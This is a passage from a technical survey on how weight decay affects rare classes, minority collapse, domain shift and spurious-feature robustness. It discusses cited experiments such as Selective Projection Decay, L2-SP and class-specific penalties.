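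Pinto and colleagues support the result with a simplified model that treats each example's representation as a set of free parameters and penalises them along with the last layer's weights. If both penalties equal λ and there are N training examples, the best solution ignores every token that occurs fewer than about λ²N² times. With a million examples and λ = 0.00001, the cutoff is 100 occurrences, and doubling λ raises it to 400. The cutoff arises because the penalty acts on two factors that are multiplied together, as in the two-layer product model. These cutoffs don't carry over directly to language models, because actual weight decay penalises the weights that produce the representation, not the representation itself.

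### Some classes lose without being rare

In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at several values of λ and averaged 20 runs for each. As λ increased, test accuracy rose for some classes and fell for others, even though ImageNet's 1,000 classes are nearly equal in size.

They then tested, for each class, the hypothesis that decay improves accuracy. At 95% confidence, they rejected it for 30.3% of classes with the ResNet-50, 17.1% with a DenseNet-121 and 78.8% with a ConvNeXt-Tiny. The test doesn't measure how much accuracy those classes lost. The ConvNeXt figure may also mean the decay was too strong for that network in general, since a poor setting would lower accuracy on most classes.

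The paper's most dramatic example, a drop from 68% to 46% for the class "barn spider", came from randomly cropping the training images, not from weight decay. Still, the weight decay results show that rarity can't explain every uneven effect. Some of the affected classes may depend on spurious features that nobody has labelled, because ImageNet's photographs have natural backgrounds, even though the dataset was not built to contain a particular shortcut.

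### Minority collapse

When some classes are extremely rare, a network can stop distinguishing them from one another. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) call this minority collapse in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*. Their simplified model also treats the representations as free variables. Instead of using weight decay, it limits the average squared norm of the representations and that of the last layer's class weight vectors.

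Let R be the number of examples in each frequent class divided by the number in each rare class. When R is large, frequent classes dominate the loss, so the model uses its limited norm to separate them. The weight vectors of the rare classes move closer together as R grows. Fang and colleagues prove that these vectors converge as R goes to infinity, and their numerical solutions show that they become identical beyond some finite R. Once they are identical, for any given input, the model assigns all rare classes the same probability.

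Image networks trained on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 behaved as predicted. In a VGG13 network, collapse occurred at a lower R with λ = 0.005 than with λ = 0.0005. Weaker decay raises the R needed for collapse, but a large enough R can still cause it.

Collapse can require an enormous imbalance. With seven frequent classes, a ResNet-18 collapsed at R = 5,000 on CIFAR-10, which leaves one image in each rare class, and at R = 3,000 on FashionMNIST, which leaves two. Waterbirds and CelebA are far less imbalanced, and each has only two labels, so there is little room for several rare classes to merge.

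As the balance formula suggests, repeating the rare examples counteracts the collapse because it increases p while λ stays the same. In one FashionMNIST test with R = 1,000, it raised a VGG11's accuracy on the rare classes from 20.3% to 57.2%. But repeating them often enough to equalise the classes never gave the best test accuracy, probably because the network memorised the few images it had.

### Tuned decay on long-tailed image data

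The main evidence against weight decay harming rare classes comes from research on long-tailed recognition, where a few classes have many images and many classes have few. Alshammari, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing*, observed that without decay the last layer's weight vectors grow much longer for frequent classes than for rare ones, which biases predictions towards the frequent classes. Decay subtracts more from a long vector than from a short one, so it makes the lengths more equal.

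They tested this on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class has 100 times as many training images as the smallest. In the table, frequent classes have more than 100 training images and rare ones fewer than 20. The test set has the same number of images from each class. "Rescaled" means they reduced the differences in length between the class vectors after training.

| Training | Frequent classes | Rare classes | All classes |
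|---|---|---|---|
| No decay | 64.05 | 11.43 | 38.38 |
| No decay, rescaled | 59.54 | 25.93 | 42.00 |
| Tuned decay | 76.94 | 12.17 | 46.08 |
| Tuned decay, rescaled | 73.11 | 30.10 | 51.31 |
| Tuned decay, last layer retrained with class weights | 77.00 | 13.60 | 47.09 |
| The same, with decay during retraining | 72.77 | 31.80 | 52.42 |

Tuned decay alone improved results on rare classes by less than a point and on frequent ones by almost 13, which widened the gap between them. After rescaling, the network trained with decay did 4 points better on rare classes than the one trained without it, so decay had not damaged the representation of those classes. The class weights also did little until the researchers applied decay during retraining, much as group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA needed strong decay or early stopping.

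Hasegawa and Sato (2023), in *Exploring Weight Balancing on Long-Tailed Recognition Problem*, obtained similar results on the same dataset with a larger network. Decay raised accuracy from 11.9% to 13.9% on rare classes and from 64.6% to 75.9% on frequent ones. Adjusting the last layer for class frequency then raised rare-class accuracy to 29.5%. Decay also made the classes easier to separate in the representation, and the ratio of between-class to within-class variation on test images rose from 42 to 107. Applying decay only to the convolutional layers gave most of this benefit, which they think may come from a higher effective learning rate.

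Rare classes gained much more on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species. In Alshammari and colleagues' experiments, tuning weight decay alone raised rare-class accuracy from 43.9% to 61.5%. Their untuned baseline was weak, though. An earlier network they cite reached 57.2% with ordinary training. On both iNaturalist and CIFAR-100, they chose λ using the same images on which they reported accuracy, so the gains may be slightly inflated.

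These results conflict less with minority collapse than they seem to. λ was chosen for overall accuracy on class-balanced images, which would have ruled out settings that badly harmed many classes. Hasegawa and Sato also cite theoretical work by Thrampoulidis and colleagues (2022) in which suitable regularisation, including weight decay, avoids the collapse. Tuning may also explain why decay had almost no effect on demographic subgroups in the 2026 fairness benchmark.

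### Other reasons why models neglect rare words

Papers from 2025 and 2026 attribute much of the neglect of rare words to causes other than weight decay. In *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, Kar (2026) shows that Adam-type optimisers can give a rare token too little probability even without weight decay (λ = 0). On most steps the token is absent, and the loss pushes its score down slightly. When the token appears, the loss pushes its score up strongly, but the large gradient also increases v, the running average of squared gradients, so the optimiser scales down the upward step. v then shrinks over the long gap before the token appears again, which makes the downward steps larger.

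The bias depends on κ, the average number of steps between a token's appearances divided by the number of steps over which the optimiser averages v. With RMSProp (Adam without momentum), a token that appears at regular intervals ends up with a probability that is 77% of its true frequency at κ = 1 and 3% at κ = 10. With batches of 4,096 tokens and v averaged over about 20 steps, κ exceeds 1 for any token rarer than about one in 82,000. Plain SGD does not have this bias in this model.

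Pinto and colleagues used AdamW at every λ, so this bias could explain part of the gap between rare and frequent tokens at λ = 0. It doesn't by itself explain why the gap widened as λ increased. Another possible cause is noise in rare tokens' embeddings. *Stop Jostling* (2026) argues that cross-entropy adds this noise by adjusting the embeddings even when the text is unrelated to those tokens.

Vocabulary size also affects rare words. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that larger vocabularies lowered the loss on the 2,500 most frequent words and raised it on the 20,000 rarest, while the average loss fell. The loss on rare words can therefore rise while the average falls, even if weight decay stays the same.

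### How to separate rarity from a shortcut

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying class size and background independently, then training at several values of λ in each of four conditions:

| | Background unrelated to the label | Background matches the label in 95% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds | Neither cause | Shortcut |
| Few waterbirds | Rarity | Both causes |

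If rarity is responsible, stronger decay should lower accuracy on the few waterbirds regardless of background. If the shortcut is responsible, accuracy should fall mainly on birds with mismatched backgrounds, even when the classes are the same size. The design can't remove rarity completely, because mismatched examples must be a minority for the background to predict the label.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. In an appendix, Pinto and colleagues report training a small ResNet on balanced CIFAR-10 and on an imbalanced version with between 91 and 5,000 images per class, without adding a shortcut to either. Strong decay lowered test accuracy fairly evenly across classes in the balanced version, but hurt the rarer classes more in the imbalanced one. This is better evidence of harm from rarity than their language-model results, because accuracy was measured on images not used in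 training.

None of the digits in Ortega's experiment were rare, yet very strong decay still made the networks rely more on the shortcut. The simulation by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues varied both group size and the shortcut's signal, but to study model size, not weight decay. None of these three studies varied rarity, the shortcut and weight decay together.

An easier test would reuse existing Waterbirds networks. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one such network on images with plain grey backgrounds and showed that the background, not the rarity of the group, caused most of the errors. Repeating that test on networks trained with different values of λ would show whether the background also causes most of the additional errors under strong decay.

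## Does weight decay help when the test data come from a new domain?

Weight decay can help in a new domain, but on most datasets it does so only when it also raises accuracy in the training domains. Few studies have varied decay alone under domain shift. During fine-tuning, ordinary decay can erase pretrained features that are useful in the new domain.

### Changed proportions and unseen domains

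On Waterbirds, the test images come from the same four groups as the training images, only in different proportions, so retraining the last layer on balanced data can correct many of the errors. The problem is harder when the test domain is missing from training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a benchmark for this problem called DomainBed. It has seven image datasets, each with several domains, and a network trains on all the domains but one and is tested on the one left out. In the PACS dataset, for example, it might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and be tested on sketches.

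A shift to a new domain does not always involve a spurious feature. Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that Colored MNIST is the only DomainBed dataset with a strong spurious feature whose relation to the label reverses in the test domain. In the other six, the images change while their relation to the label stays the same. A network trained on photographs can fail on sketches simply because its features respond poorly to line drawings.

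The same penalty can help with one kind of change and hurt with the other. Take the two-feature ridge example with σ = 1, where u determines the label and s agrees with it on 95% of examples. Suppose a new domain keeps that proportion but adds independent noise of variance 0.1 to both features, as a worse camera might. If x stands for the features before the noise, the expected squared error in the new domain is

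E(y − w·x)² + 0.1‖w‖²

This has the same minimum as the training objective with λ = 0.1, so that penalty is the best one for the new domain. It gives an error of 0.073, compared with 0.100 for the unpenalised weights, because using both features averages out some of the noise. But if the new domain has no noise and s disagrees with the label on 95% of examples, the penalised weights have an error of 0.24 and the unpenalised weights have none.

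Results on optimisers also differ between minority groups and new domains. Adam did better than SGD on minority groups in Vasudeva and colleagues' experiments. Naganuma and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models, mostly for tasks with new test domains, and found that adaptive optimisers such as Adam did worse under the shift in 10 of 12 tasks. The two studies differ in other ways too, but findings about minority groups need to be tested on new domains before anyone applies them there.

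### Experiments with new domains

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared more than 3,000 models on familiar and shifted test data. For most datasets, once they rescaled both axes, the models fell close to a straight line, so accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy under the shift. Changing the regularisation moved models along this line but not off it. This held for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a later collection of similar images, with λ from 0.00001 to 100,000. On data like these, weight decay improves accuracy under the shift only if it also improves accuracy on familiar data, so researchers can tune λ on ordinary held-out images.

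Wildlife photographs in the iWildCam dataset were an exception. The pictures come from automatic cameras, and the test pictures come from cameras not used in training, which differ in angle, lighting and background. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, using Adam at several learning rates and weight decay strengths of λ = 0, 0.001 and 0.01. Networks with some decay tended to do better on new cameras than networks without it that scored equally well on familiar cameras. But the best networks on both familiar and new cameras used no decay. For networks trained from random weights, the measurement error was too large to show any effect.

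A network can rise above the line by losing accuracy on familiar cameras faster than on new ones, so being above the line is not in itself a benefit. The paper's theory does describe a shift in which a ridge penalty improves robustness. The training data must vary more in some directions than in others, and the test data must have equal noise added in every direction. The noise then swamps the low-variance directions, where the penalty shrinks the weights most. However, the iWildCam experiment does not show that a change of camera resembles added noise.

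DomainBed provides only indirect evidence, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned weight decay together with the learning rate, batch size and dropout and did not isolate its effect. They ran 20 random trials per method and test domain, drawing the decay strength λ from between 0.000001 and 0.01 on the five datasets other than the two MNIST variants. Ordinary training beat the best published results, with 85.7% accuracy against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in four visual styles. None of eight specialised methods beat ordinary training's average over all seven datasets by more than a percentage point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning explain ordinary training's strong results.

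Their results do give a rough idea of how much better settings could help. When they chose settings using labelled images from the test domain, ordinary training improved from 47.2% to 52.7% on Terra Incognita, another set of wildlife photographs. On the other four datasets with tuned decay, the change was between −0.4 and +1.4 points. A different λ within the range they searched would probably help little on those four.

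*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) has similar limits. It compared 64 combinations of six settings, including weight decay, for each of 22 test domains. On the two of its four datasets where Zaveri measured test-domain accuracy for all 64, the combination with the best accuracy on held-out images from the training domains was on average only 0.9 points below the best combination in the test domain. A rule that also rewarded consistent accuracy across the training domains did no better on two fresh datasets, where its average gain was 0.1 points (95% interval −0.7 to +1.0).

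Weight decay can hardly have influenced these results, because each network trained for only 200 steps with AdamW. Even at the highest learning rate, about 0.003, and the highest λ, 0.01, an unused weight would have shrunk by only 0.6%. The study supports using ordinary validation to choose settings in general, but it doesn't test whether strong decay helps or hurts in a new domain.

### The best ridge penalty under a shift

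More can be proved about the best λ for ridge regression. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) study test data whose inputs can have a different covariance from the training data, which they call covariate shift, or whose true weights can differ, which they call regression shift. They also allow λ to be negative, which rewards large weights.

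The simplest result applies when the true weights are random and equally large on average in every direction. With p features and n examples, the best penalty is then

λ = (p/n) × (noise variance)/(squared norm of the true weights)

With 100 features, 1,000 examples and a noise-to-signal ratio of 1, this gives λ = 0.1. The formula does not include the covariance of the test inputs, so covariate shift leaves the best λ unchanged and ordinary cross-validation can find it. But a shortcut violates the assumption, because the true weights are then zero on s but nonzero on u.

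The best λ can be negative when the true weights favour some directions, though under covariate shift this requires more features than examples. Patil and colleagues work out a case where the training inputs vary equally in all directions, the label noise is low, and the test inputs vary more than average along the direction of the true weights. A model with more features than examples shrinks the true weights even at λ = 0, much as scarce data act like an extra penalty in Bombari and Mondelli's analysis. A negative λ cancels part of that shrinkage.

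Regression shift can make the best λ negative even when there are more examples than features. One feature is enough to see why. Let x have variance 1, let y = θx in training and y = θ′x in the new domain, and suppose there is no noise and no shortage of data. Ridge gives the weight θ/(1 + λ), and the error in the new domain is zero when that weight equals θ′, which means

λ = θ/θ′ − 1

The best λ is 0 in the training domain. In the new domain, it is −0.5 if the feature's effect doubles and 1 if the effect halves.

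A broken shortcut can push the best penalty in either direction. In the two-feature example with σ = 1, let the model see u plus noise of variance ν, and let s be unrelated to the label in the new domain. The mean squared error there is (1 − w_u)² + νw_u² + w_s², with these results:

| Noise in u (ν) | Best λ in the training domain | Error in the new domain at λ = 0 | Best λ in the new domain | Error at that λ |
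|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.110 | −0.046 | 0.049 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.988 | 1.1 | 0.657 |

With a little noise, a slightly negative λ offsets the variance the noise adds to u and moves weight from s back to u. With a lot of noise, a strong positive penalty helps, as it did for the minority in the earlier example with a noisy u. In all three rows, λ = 0 would score best on validation data from the training domain, so those scores can't be used to tell the rows apart.

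Patil and colleagues also found that the best λ can be negative on real data. They used ridge regression to predict the value of a handwritten digit, then removed some digits from the test set. The best λ was 1.03 with all digits present, 0.48 without the fours, 0 without the threes and fours, and −0.48 without the twos, threes and fours. This experiment involves no shortcut, but it shows that a modest shift can greatly change the best penalty. In deep networks, a negative λ would be hard to use with cross-entropy, which already pushes weights to grow without limit.

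### Towards zero or towards the pretrained weights

Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights w₀, which may encode features that the fine-tuning data hardly use. Ordinary decay shrinks those weights towards zero, as it seems to have done to BERT in the MultiNLI experiments. A method called L2-SP penalises the distance from the pretrained weights instead:

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖²

With ordinary decay, the earlier balance formula gives a feature that appears in a share p of the training examples a weight of p/(p + λ). With L2-SP the weight is

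w = (p + λw₀)/(p + λ)

With p = 0.1%, λ = 0.001 and a pretrained weight of 1, ordinary decay halves the weight and L2-SP leaves it at 1. L2-SP also keeps features that never appear in fine-tuning, so a network fine-tuned on photographs could keep the pencil-stroke features it would need for sketches. But L2-SP protects shortcuts from pretraining just as well, and it makes it harder to learn any feature whose pretrained weight is zero.

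In practice L2-SP is hard to tune. According to *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025), a small λ gives poor accuracy under distribution shift and a large one stops the network from fitting the new task. One way around this is to exempt some parameters from the penalty, which made L2-SP work much better in the experiments of *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026). The network could then learn a new feature with small hidden weights and scale it up through the output weights with little penalty.

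The distinction disappears for LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning large models. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and adds to them the product of two small trainable matrices. This product starts at zero, so ordinary decay on the matrices pulls the model towards its pretrained state.

### Selective Projection Decay

Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, argue that L2-SP fails because it pulls on every layer at every step. Their alternative, Selective Projection Decay or SPD, decides for each layer separately:

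1. Compute the gradient g of the loss for the layer, and take an ordinary Adam step from w to w̃.
2. Compute c = −g·(w − w₀).
3. If c is zero or positive, keep w̃. If c is negative, replace it with w̃ − λr(w̃ − w₀).

If c is negative, moving the layer slightly back towards its pretrained weights would lower the loss. The rule comes from treating λ as a parameter that gradient descent could adjust. c has the same sign as the derivative of the loss with respect to λ, so when c is negative, a larger λ would reduce the loss.

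The size of the correction depends on r = max(0, d̃ − d)/d̃, where d and d̃ are the layer's distances from its pretrained weights before and after the step. If a step takes a layer from distance 1.00 to 1.02, the correction returns it to 1.00 with λ = 1 and moves it to 0.98 with λ = 2.

The rule depends only on the training loss, so a layer that steadily lowers this loss is not penalized, whether it learns a shortcut or an invariant feature. SPD therefore differs from penalties designed to target spurious features, and any protection it gives depends on the pretrained network having useful features to preserve.

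Tian and colleagues tested it on DomainNet, which has 345 classes of objects in six styles. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, on one style at a time, using AdamW, L2-SP or SPD with λ = 1. The table gives accuracy on the training style and the average over the other five. (For SPD trained on paintings, the paper prints an average of 36.9%, but its five scores average 39.6%.)

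| Training style | AdamW, same style | L2-SP, same style | SPD, same style | AdamW, other styles | L2-SP, other styles | SPD, other styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 84.8 | 82.3 | 87.1 | 39.3 | 37.3 | 45.9 |
| Clip art | 79.9 | 79.7 | 81.4 | 36.4 | 36.5 | 41.4 |
| Paintings | 74.9 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 35.5 | 33.6 | 39.6 |
| Sketches | 72.3 | 71.1 | 74.0 | 34.3 | 35.8 | 39.4 |
| Quick drawings | 68.7 | 62.2 | 66.8 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 16.7 |
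| Infographics | 52.7 | 53.3 | 56.4 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 40.8 |

SPD improved accuracy on the other styles in every row, by 6.5 points on average, while L2-SP did about as well as AdamW. This doesn't show that decay towards zero did any damage, because the settings for all the methods include a weight decay of 0.1 and the paper has no run without it. With the learning rate of 0.00002, that decay would also shrink an unused weight by only 18% over 100,000 steps.

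Tian and colleagues fine-tuned on clip art with 12 values of λ for each method to check whether L2-SP just needed a different strength. The next table gives some of the results. Accuracy on other styles is the average over photographs, sketches, quick drawings and paintings. The two methods use different scales for λ.

| Method | λ | Distance from pretrained weights | Clip art | Other styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
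| No penalty | 0 | 0.59 | 79.9 | 41.3 |
| L2-SP | 0.0006 | 0.39 | 79.3 | 41.8 |
| L2-SP | 0.001 | 0.34 | 78.9 | 41.1 |
| L2-SP | 0.01 | 0.14 | 69.7 | 37.2 |
| L2-SP | 0.1 | 0.03 | 27.3 | 14.9 |
| SPD | 0.5 | 0.48 | 79.9 | 41.8 |
| SPD | 1.5 | 0.34 | 80.7 | 45.3 |
| SPD | 1.9 | 0.32 | 80.8 | 45.8 |

No strength of L2-SP improved accuracy on the other styles by more than half a point. The weakest L2-SP penalties, which should have had almost no effect, gave results between 40.6% and 41.7%, so differences of about a point are probably noise. SPD's gain of more than four points is much larger than that.

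Tian and colleagues attribute the gain to staying close to the pretrained weights, and under SPD, distance from those weights had a correlation of −0.96 with accuracy on other styles. But L2-SP at λ = 0.001 and SPD at λ = 1.5 ended at the same distance, 0.34, and SPD scored 4.1 points higher on the other styles. Distance alone can't explain the gain, so which layers move, and when, must also matter.

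Pulling all weights equally towards their pretrained values, as L2-SP does, sometimes works well too. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned networks to label every pixel of a photograph, then tested them on images with fog, blur, noise or altered brightness. The average score, which measures overlap with the correct regions, rose from 44.0 with plain fine-tuning to 56.7 with L2-SP and 60.1 with SPD.

On ImageNet, by contrast, L2-SP did not help. CLIP's average accuracy on four altered versions of the dataset was 48.6% before fine-tuning, 47.0% after plain fine-tuning, 46.1% with L2-SP and 50.1% with SPD. On the version with artistic renditions of objects, plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 56.8% to 43.1%, evidently by damaging features that CLIP already had, and SPD recovered less than half of that loss.

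*FRAMES-VQA* (2025) includes SPD among the baselines in a benchmark of questions about images, and *MAPS* (2025) builds on it for models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. Tian and colleagues caution that SPD's benefit depends on how well pretraining covered the new domain. No network that they fine-tuned on another style got more than 16% of the quick drawings right, and for the one fine-tuned on paintings, SPD lowered accuracy on those drawings from 8.6% to 6.4%.

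## Can an unequal penalty keep invariant features and remove spurious ones?

An unequal penalty can keep invariant features and remove spurious ones, but it needs information that a single training set usually doesn't contain. Researchers have supplied this information as hand-labelled features, estimated causal effects, group labels or several training domains, or have made an assumption about the data instead. Most of the resulting penalties beat ordinary training. But few of the experiments show that uniform decay was harmful, because the same information might have helped just as much with uniform decay.

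### What the penalty has to know

In the two-feature ridge example with σ = 1, u determines the label and s has a correlation of ρ = 0.9 with it. With separate penalties λ_u and λ_s, the solution is

w_u = (1 + λ_s − ρ²)/D and w_s = λ_u·ρ/D, where D = (1 + λ_u)(1 + λ_s) − ρ²

The weight on the spurious feature s has λ_u as a factor, so the model puts weight on s only because the invariant feature is penalized. Setting λ_u to zero makes the weight on s zero, whatever the value of λ_s.

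| λ_u | λ_s | w_u | w_s | Minority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.856 | 0.065 | 0.791 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.209 | 0.647 | −0.439 |

In the last row, the heavier penalty falls on the wrong feature and the model misclassifies the minority. No uniform penalty could cause this at σ = 1, so guessing wrong about which feature is spurious can be worse than penalizing both equally. If u is noisy, exempting it from the penalty is not enough. The model also uses s to correct for the noise, so λ_s has to be large.

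Training data alone are not enough to determine which features are invariant and which are spurious. Suppose that features a and b each agree with the label on 90% of training examples, and that their errors are independent. After training, a might stay reliable while b's correlation with the label reverses, or the other way around. The training data look the same in both cases, so any penalty computed only from those data produces the same model, and more data of the same kind won't help. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem in their synthetic tests of the causal-effect penalty only because they set the effects by hand.

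### Hand-labelled words

The most direct test of unequal L2 penalties comes from Wang, Shu and Culotta (2021), in *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality*. They trained logistic regression to tell positive from negative reviews by the words they contain. Two student annotators labelled words as causal, such as "boring", or spurious, such as "Spielberg", by asking whether replacing the word would be likely to change the label. The training loss then had a separate penalty for each set of words:

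(λ_c/|C|) Σ w_c² + (λ_s/|S|) Σ w_s² + (λ_r/|R|) Σ w_r²

Here C, S and R are the causal, spurious and remaining words, and |C| is the number of words in C. The researchers tested the models on reviews whose sentiment people had reversed with as few edits as possible. The unedited words in these reviews still suggest the old label.

| Training | IMDB films | IMDB, edited | Kindle books | Kindle, edited |
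|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same L2 penalty on every word | 84.5% | 56.7% | 85.3% | 41.2% |
| Spurious words deleted | 83.5% | 63.3% | 85.0% | 51.0% |
| Penalty on spurious words only | 83.8% | 63.4% | 85.7% | 54.5% |
| Penalty on all but causal words | 84.3% | 70.0% | 85.5% | 64.1% |

On IMDB, deleting the spurious words worked as well as penalising them, so the annotators' labels can explain the gain from penalising them without unequal decay. Penalising everything except the causal words helped much more. When Wang, Shu and Culotta raised each penalty separately from zero, the penalty on causal words had the largest effect on accuracy for edited reviews, which fell as the penalty grew. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed fairly stable.

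This is good evidence that penalising invariant features can itself do harm, and it agrees with the role of λ_u in the ridge formula. But it comes from a linear model, and the table's comparison doesn't include a model without a penalty. It also doesn't show how well a uniform penalty would do if the researchers first deleted every word that the annotators had not labelled as causal.

### Estimated causal effects

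Hand-labelling is impractical for most data, so Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, estimate how much each attribute affects the label. The effect of an attribute a is

TE_a = P(y = 1 | do(a = 1)) − P(y = 1 | do(a = 0))

where "do" means that someone sets the attribute from outside, instead of merely observing it. In the linear version of the method, the penalty on an attribute's weights is their norm divided by |TE_a|. An attribute with an estimated effect of 0.05 thus gets ten times the penalty of one with an effect of 0.5.

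The estimate needs more than ordinary training data. Kumar and colleagues prove that the effect can be recovered in two cases. In the first, the label depends only on the input, as when annotators judge a text by reading it, and the researcher can generate inputs with the attribute changed. In the second, the data record every attribute that causes the label. Their proofs do not cover data in which the label produces the features.

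Estimates of an attribute's effect get worse as the shortcut gets stronger. In a synthetic text dataset with a hidden common cause, the true effect of the spurious attribute was zero. The two estimators gave −0.01 and 0.06 when the attribute was unrelated to the hidden cause, but 0.67 and 0.70 when it matched the hidden cause 99% of the time. An estimate of 0.70 gives a penalty factor of only 1.4, so the method would barely penalise the shortcut.

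Kumar and colleagues argue that the ranking of the estimated effects matters more than their exact values. They prove that with one causal feature, one spurious feature, and weights of fixed total norm, the penalty selects the causal classifier whenever the causal feature has the larger estimated effect. With more features, the estimates must differ by a large enough factor.

Their neural-network experiments leave weight decay unchanged and instead penalise the difference between the estimated effect and the change in the network's output when the attribute is changed in edited inputs. For tweets, GPT-3 rewrote the text to change signs of the author's race. The method made predictions less sensitive to the spurious attribute on all three main datasets. But on the digits and the tweets, accuracy averaged over majority and minority examples was about the same as with ordinary training. The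 five baselines did not include tuned weight decay, so these results can't show that uniform decay was at fault.

### Norm penalties on the representation

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic Representation*, use no group labels in the training loss. Their method, ElRep, adds two penalties on the matrix Φ that holds the representations of a batch of examples:

L + λ₁‖Φ‖_* + λ₂‖Φ‖_F²

The nuclear norm ‖Φ‖_* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure its size along independent directions. Like an L1 penalty, it tends to remove weak directions entirely. The squared Frobenius norm ‖Φ‖_F² is the sum of the squared singular values, and it helps keep correlated features. For example, Wen and colleagues want a network that recognises a bird's head to keep the feature for its wing as well.

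The penalty cannot distinguish a head and a wing from a head and a background. In the ridge example, the shortcut gained influence because the penalty spread weight over correlated features. ElRep relies instead on the assumption that invariant features correlate more strongly with the label than spurious ones do.

Wen and colleagues compared ElRep with weight decay on the last layer only. The table gives worst-group accuracy, and the first row comes from earlier papers.

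| Penalty added to ordinary training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 45.0 |
| Weight decay on the last layer | 78.9 ± 0.6 | 44.8 ± 3.4 |
| Nuclear norm only | 78.8 ± 0.3 | 44.1 ± 4.7 |
| Frobenius norm only | 78.0 ± 0.3 | 43.9 ± 4.0 |
| ElRep | 79.8 ± 0.4 | 52.6 ± 0.8 |

On Waterbirds, ElRep improved on the borrowed baseline by 9.8 points and weight decay by 8.9. All four penalised networks had average accuracies of 89–90%, against 97.1% for that baseline (first row), so they may differ from it in more than the penalty. ElRep's lead over weight decay was larger on CelebA, at 7.8 points, but this comes from three runs, and the weight decay results varied a lot.

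The CelebA gain may also have little to do with the gender shortcut. As Wen and colleagues strengthened either penalty, accuracy rose for blond men and women and fell for the two non-blond groups. When they cut the non-blond groups to about 1% of their original size, the trend reversed. A stronger penalty therefore seems to raise accuracy on whichever hair colour is rarer.

In a simulation with three training domains and a fourth for testing, an ordinary L2 penalty (uniform decay) reduced the squared error in the new domain from 63.9 to 13.6. The combined L1 and L2 penalty that corresponds to ElRep reduced it to 11.8. Uniform decay alone therefore achieved 96% of the combined penalty's improvement, and the remaining difference is well within the simulation's margin of error.

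### A penalty built from group labels

SCER, the method in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, uses group labels to find the two kinds of feature in the representation. It averages the representations in each group. The difference between birds of the same type on land and on water gives a spurious direction, Δ_spur. The difference between landbirds and waterbirds on the same background gives a core direction, Δ_core. For a last layer with weights β, and a covariance matrix Σ of the representations, the method measures

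R_spur = βᵀΔ_spur/√(βᵀΣβ) and R_core = βᵀΔ_core/√(βᵀΣβ)

These are the changes in the classifier's score when only the background or only the bird changes, relative to the score's overall spread. Training minimises the group DRO loss plus λ_spur·R_spur − λ_core·R_core. Doubling β leaves both quantities unchanged, so the penalty acts only on the balance between features. (The printed formula averages over the classes' weight vectors. With two classes and exactly opposite vectors, that average would be zero. The theory avoids this by using a single vector.)

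The theory assumes Gaussian groups with the same covariance and a training set with almost no minority examples. The worst-group error is then typically Φ(½R_spur − ½R_core), where Φ is now the normal distribution function. With R_core = 3, reducing R_spur from 1 to 0 lowers the error from 16% to 7%.

SCER with both penalty strengths set to zero is group DRO, so comparing the two shows what the penalty adds when both methods use the same group labels. The comparison used ColorMNIST, where a quarter of the labels are wrong and a digit's colour is the shortcut. When colour matched the label in 95% of training images, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 72.8%. When it matched in 99%, accuracy rose from 38.7% to 56.0%. The penalty therefore helps beyond the group labels, especially when minority examples are very rare. But the hyperparameter search covered learning rate and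 batch size, not weight decay, and group DRO has depended heavily on weight decay or early stopping in other experiments.

When the same paper added ElRep to group DRO, worst-group accuracy fell from 73.1% to 46.5% on ColorMNIST with an 80% colour match. ElRep's assumption fails there because colour predicts the training label better than the digit does. However, the penalties were probably too strong for a fair test. The search drew ElRep's two strengths from between 0 and 1, while Wen and colleagues had used at most 0.001 for one and 0.0001 for the other.

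### Penalising outputs, or skipping some of the decay

Spectral decoupling, from *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020), replaces the penalty on weights with one on the network's outputs. Written in terms of each training example's margin qᵢ, the loss becomes

Σ log(1 + e^(−qᵢ)) + (λ/2) Σ qᵢ²

It addresses the problem seen in the XOR model, where a feature learned early can keep the network from learning others. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified two-feature network with ordinary weight decay. The stronger one feature is, the less the trained network responds to the other.

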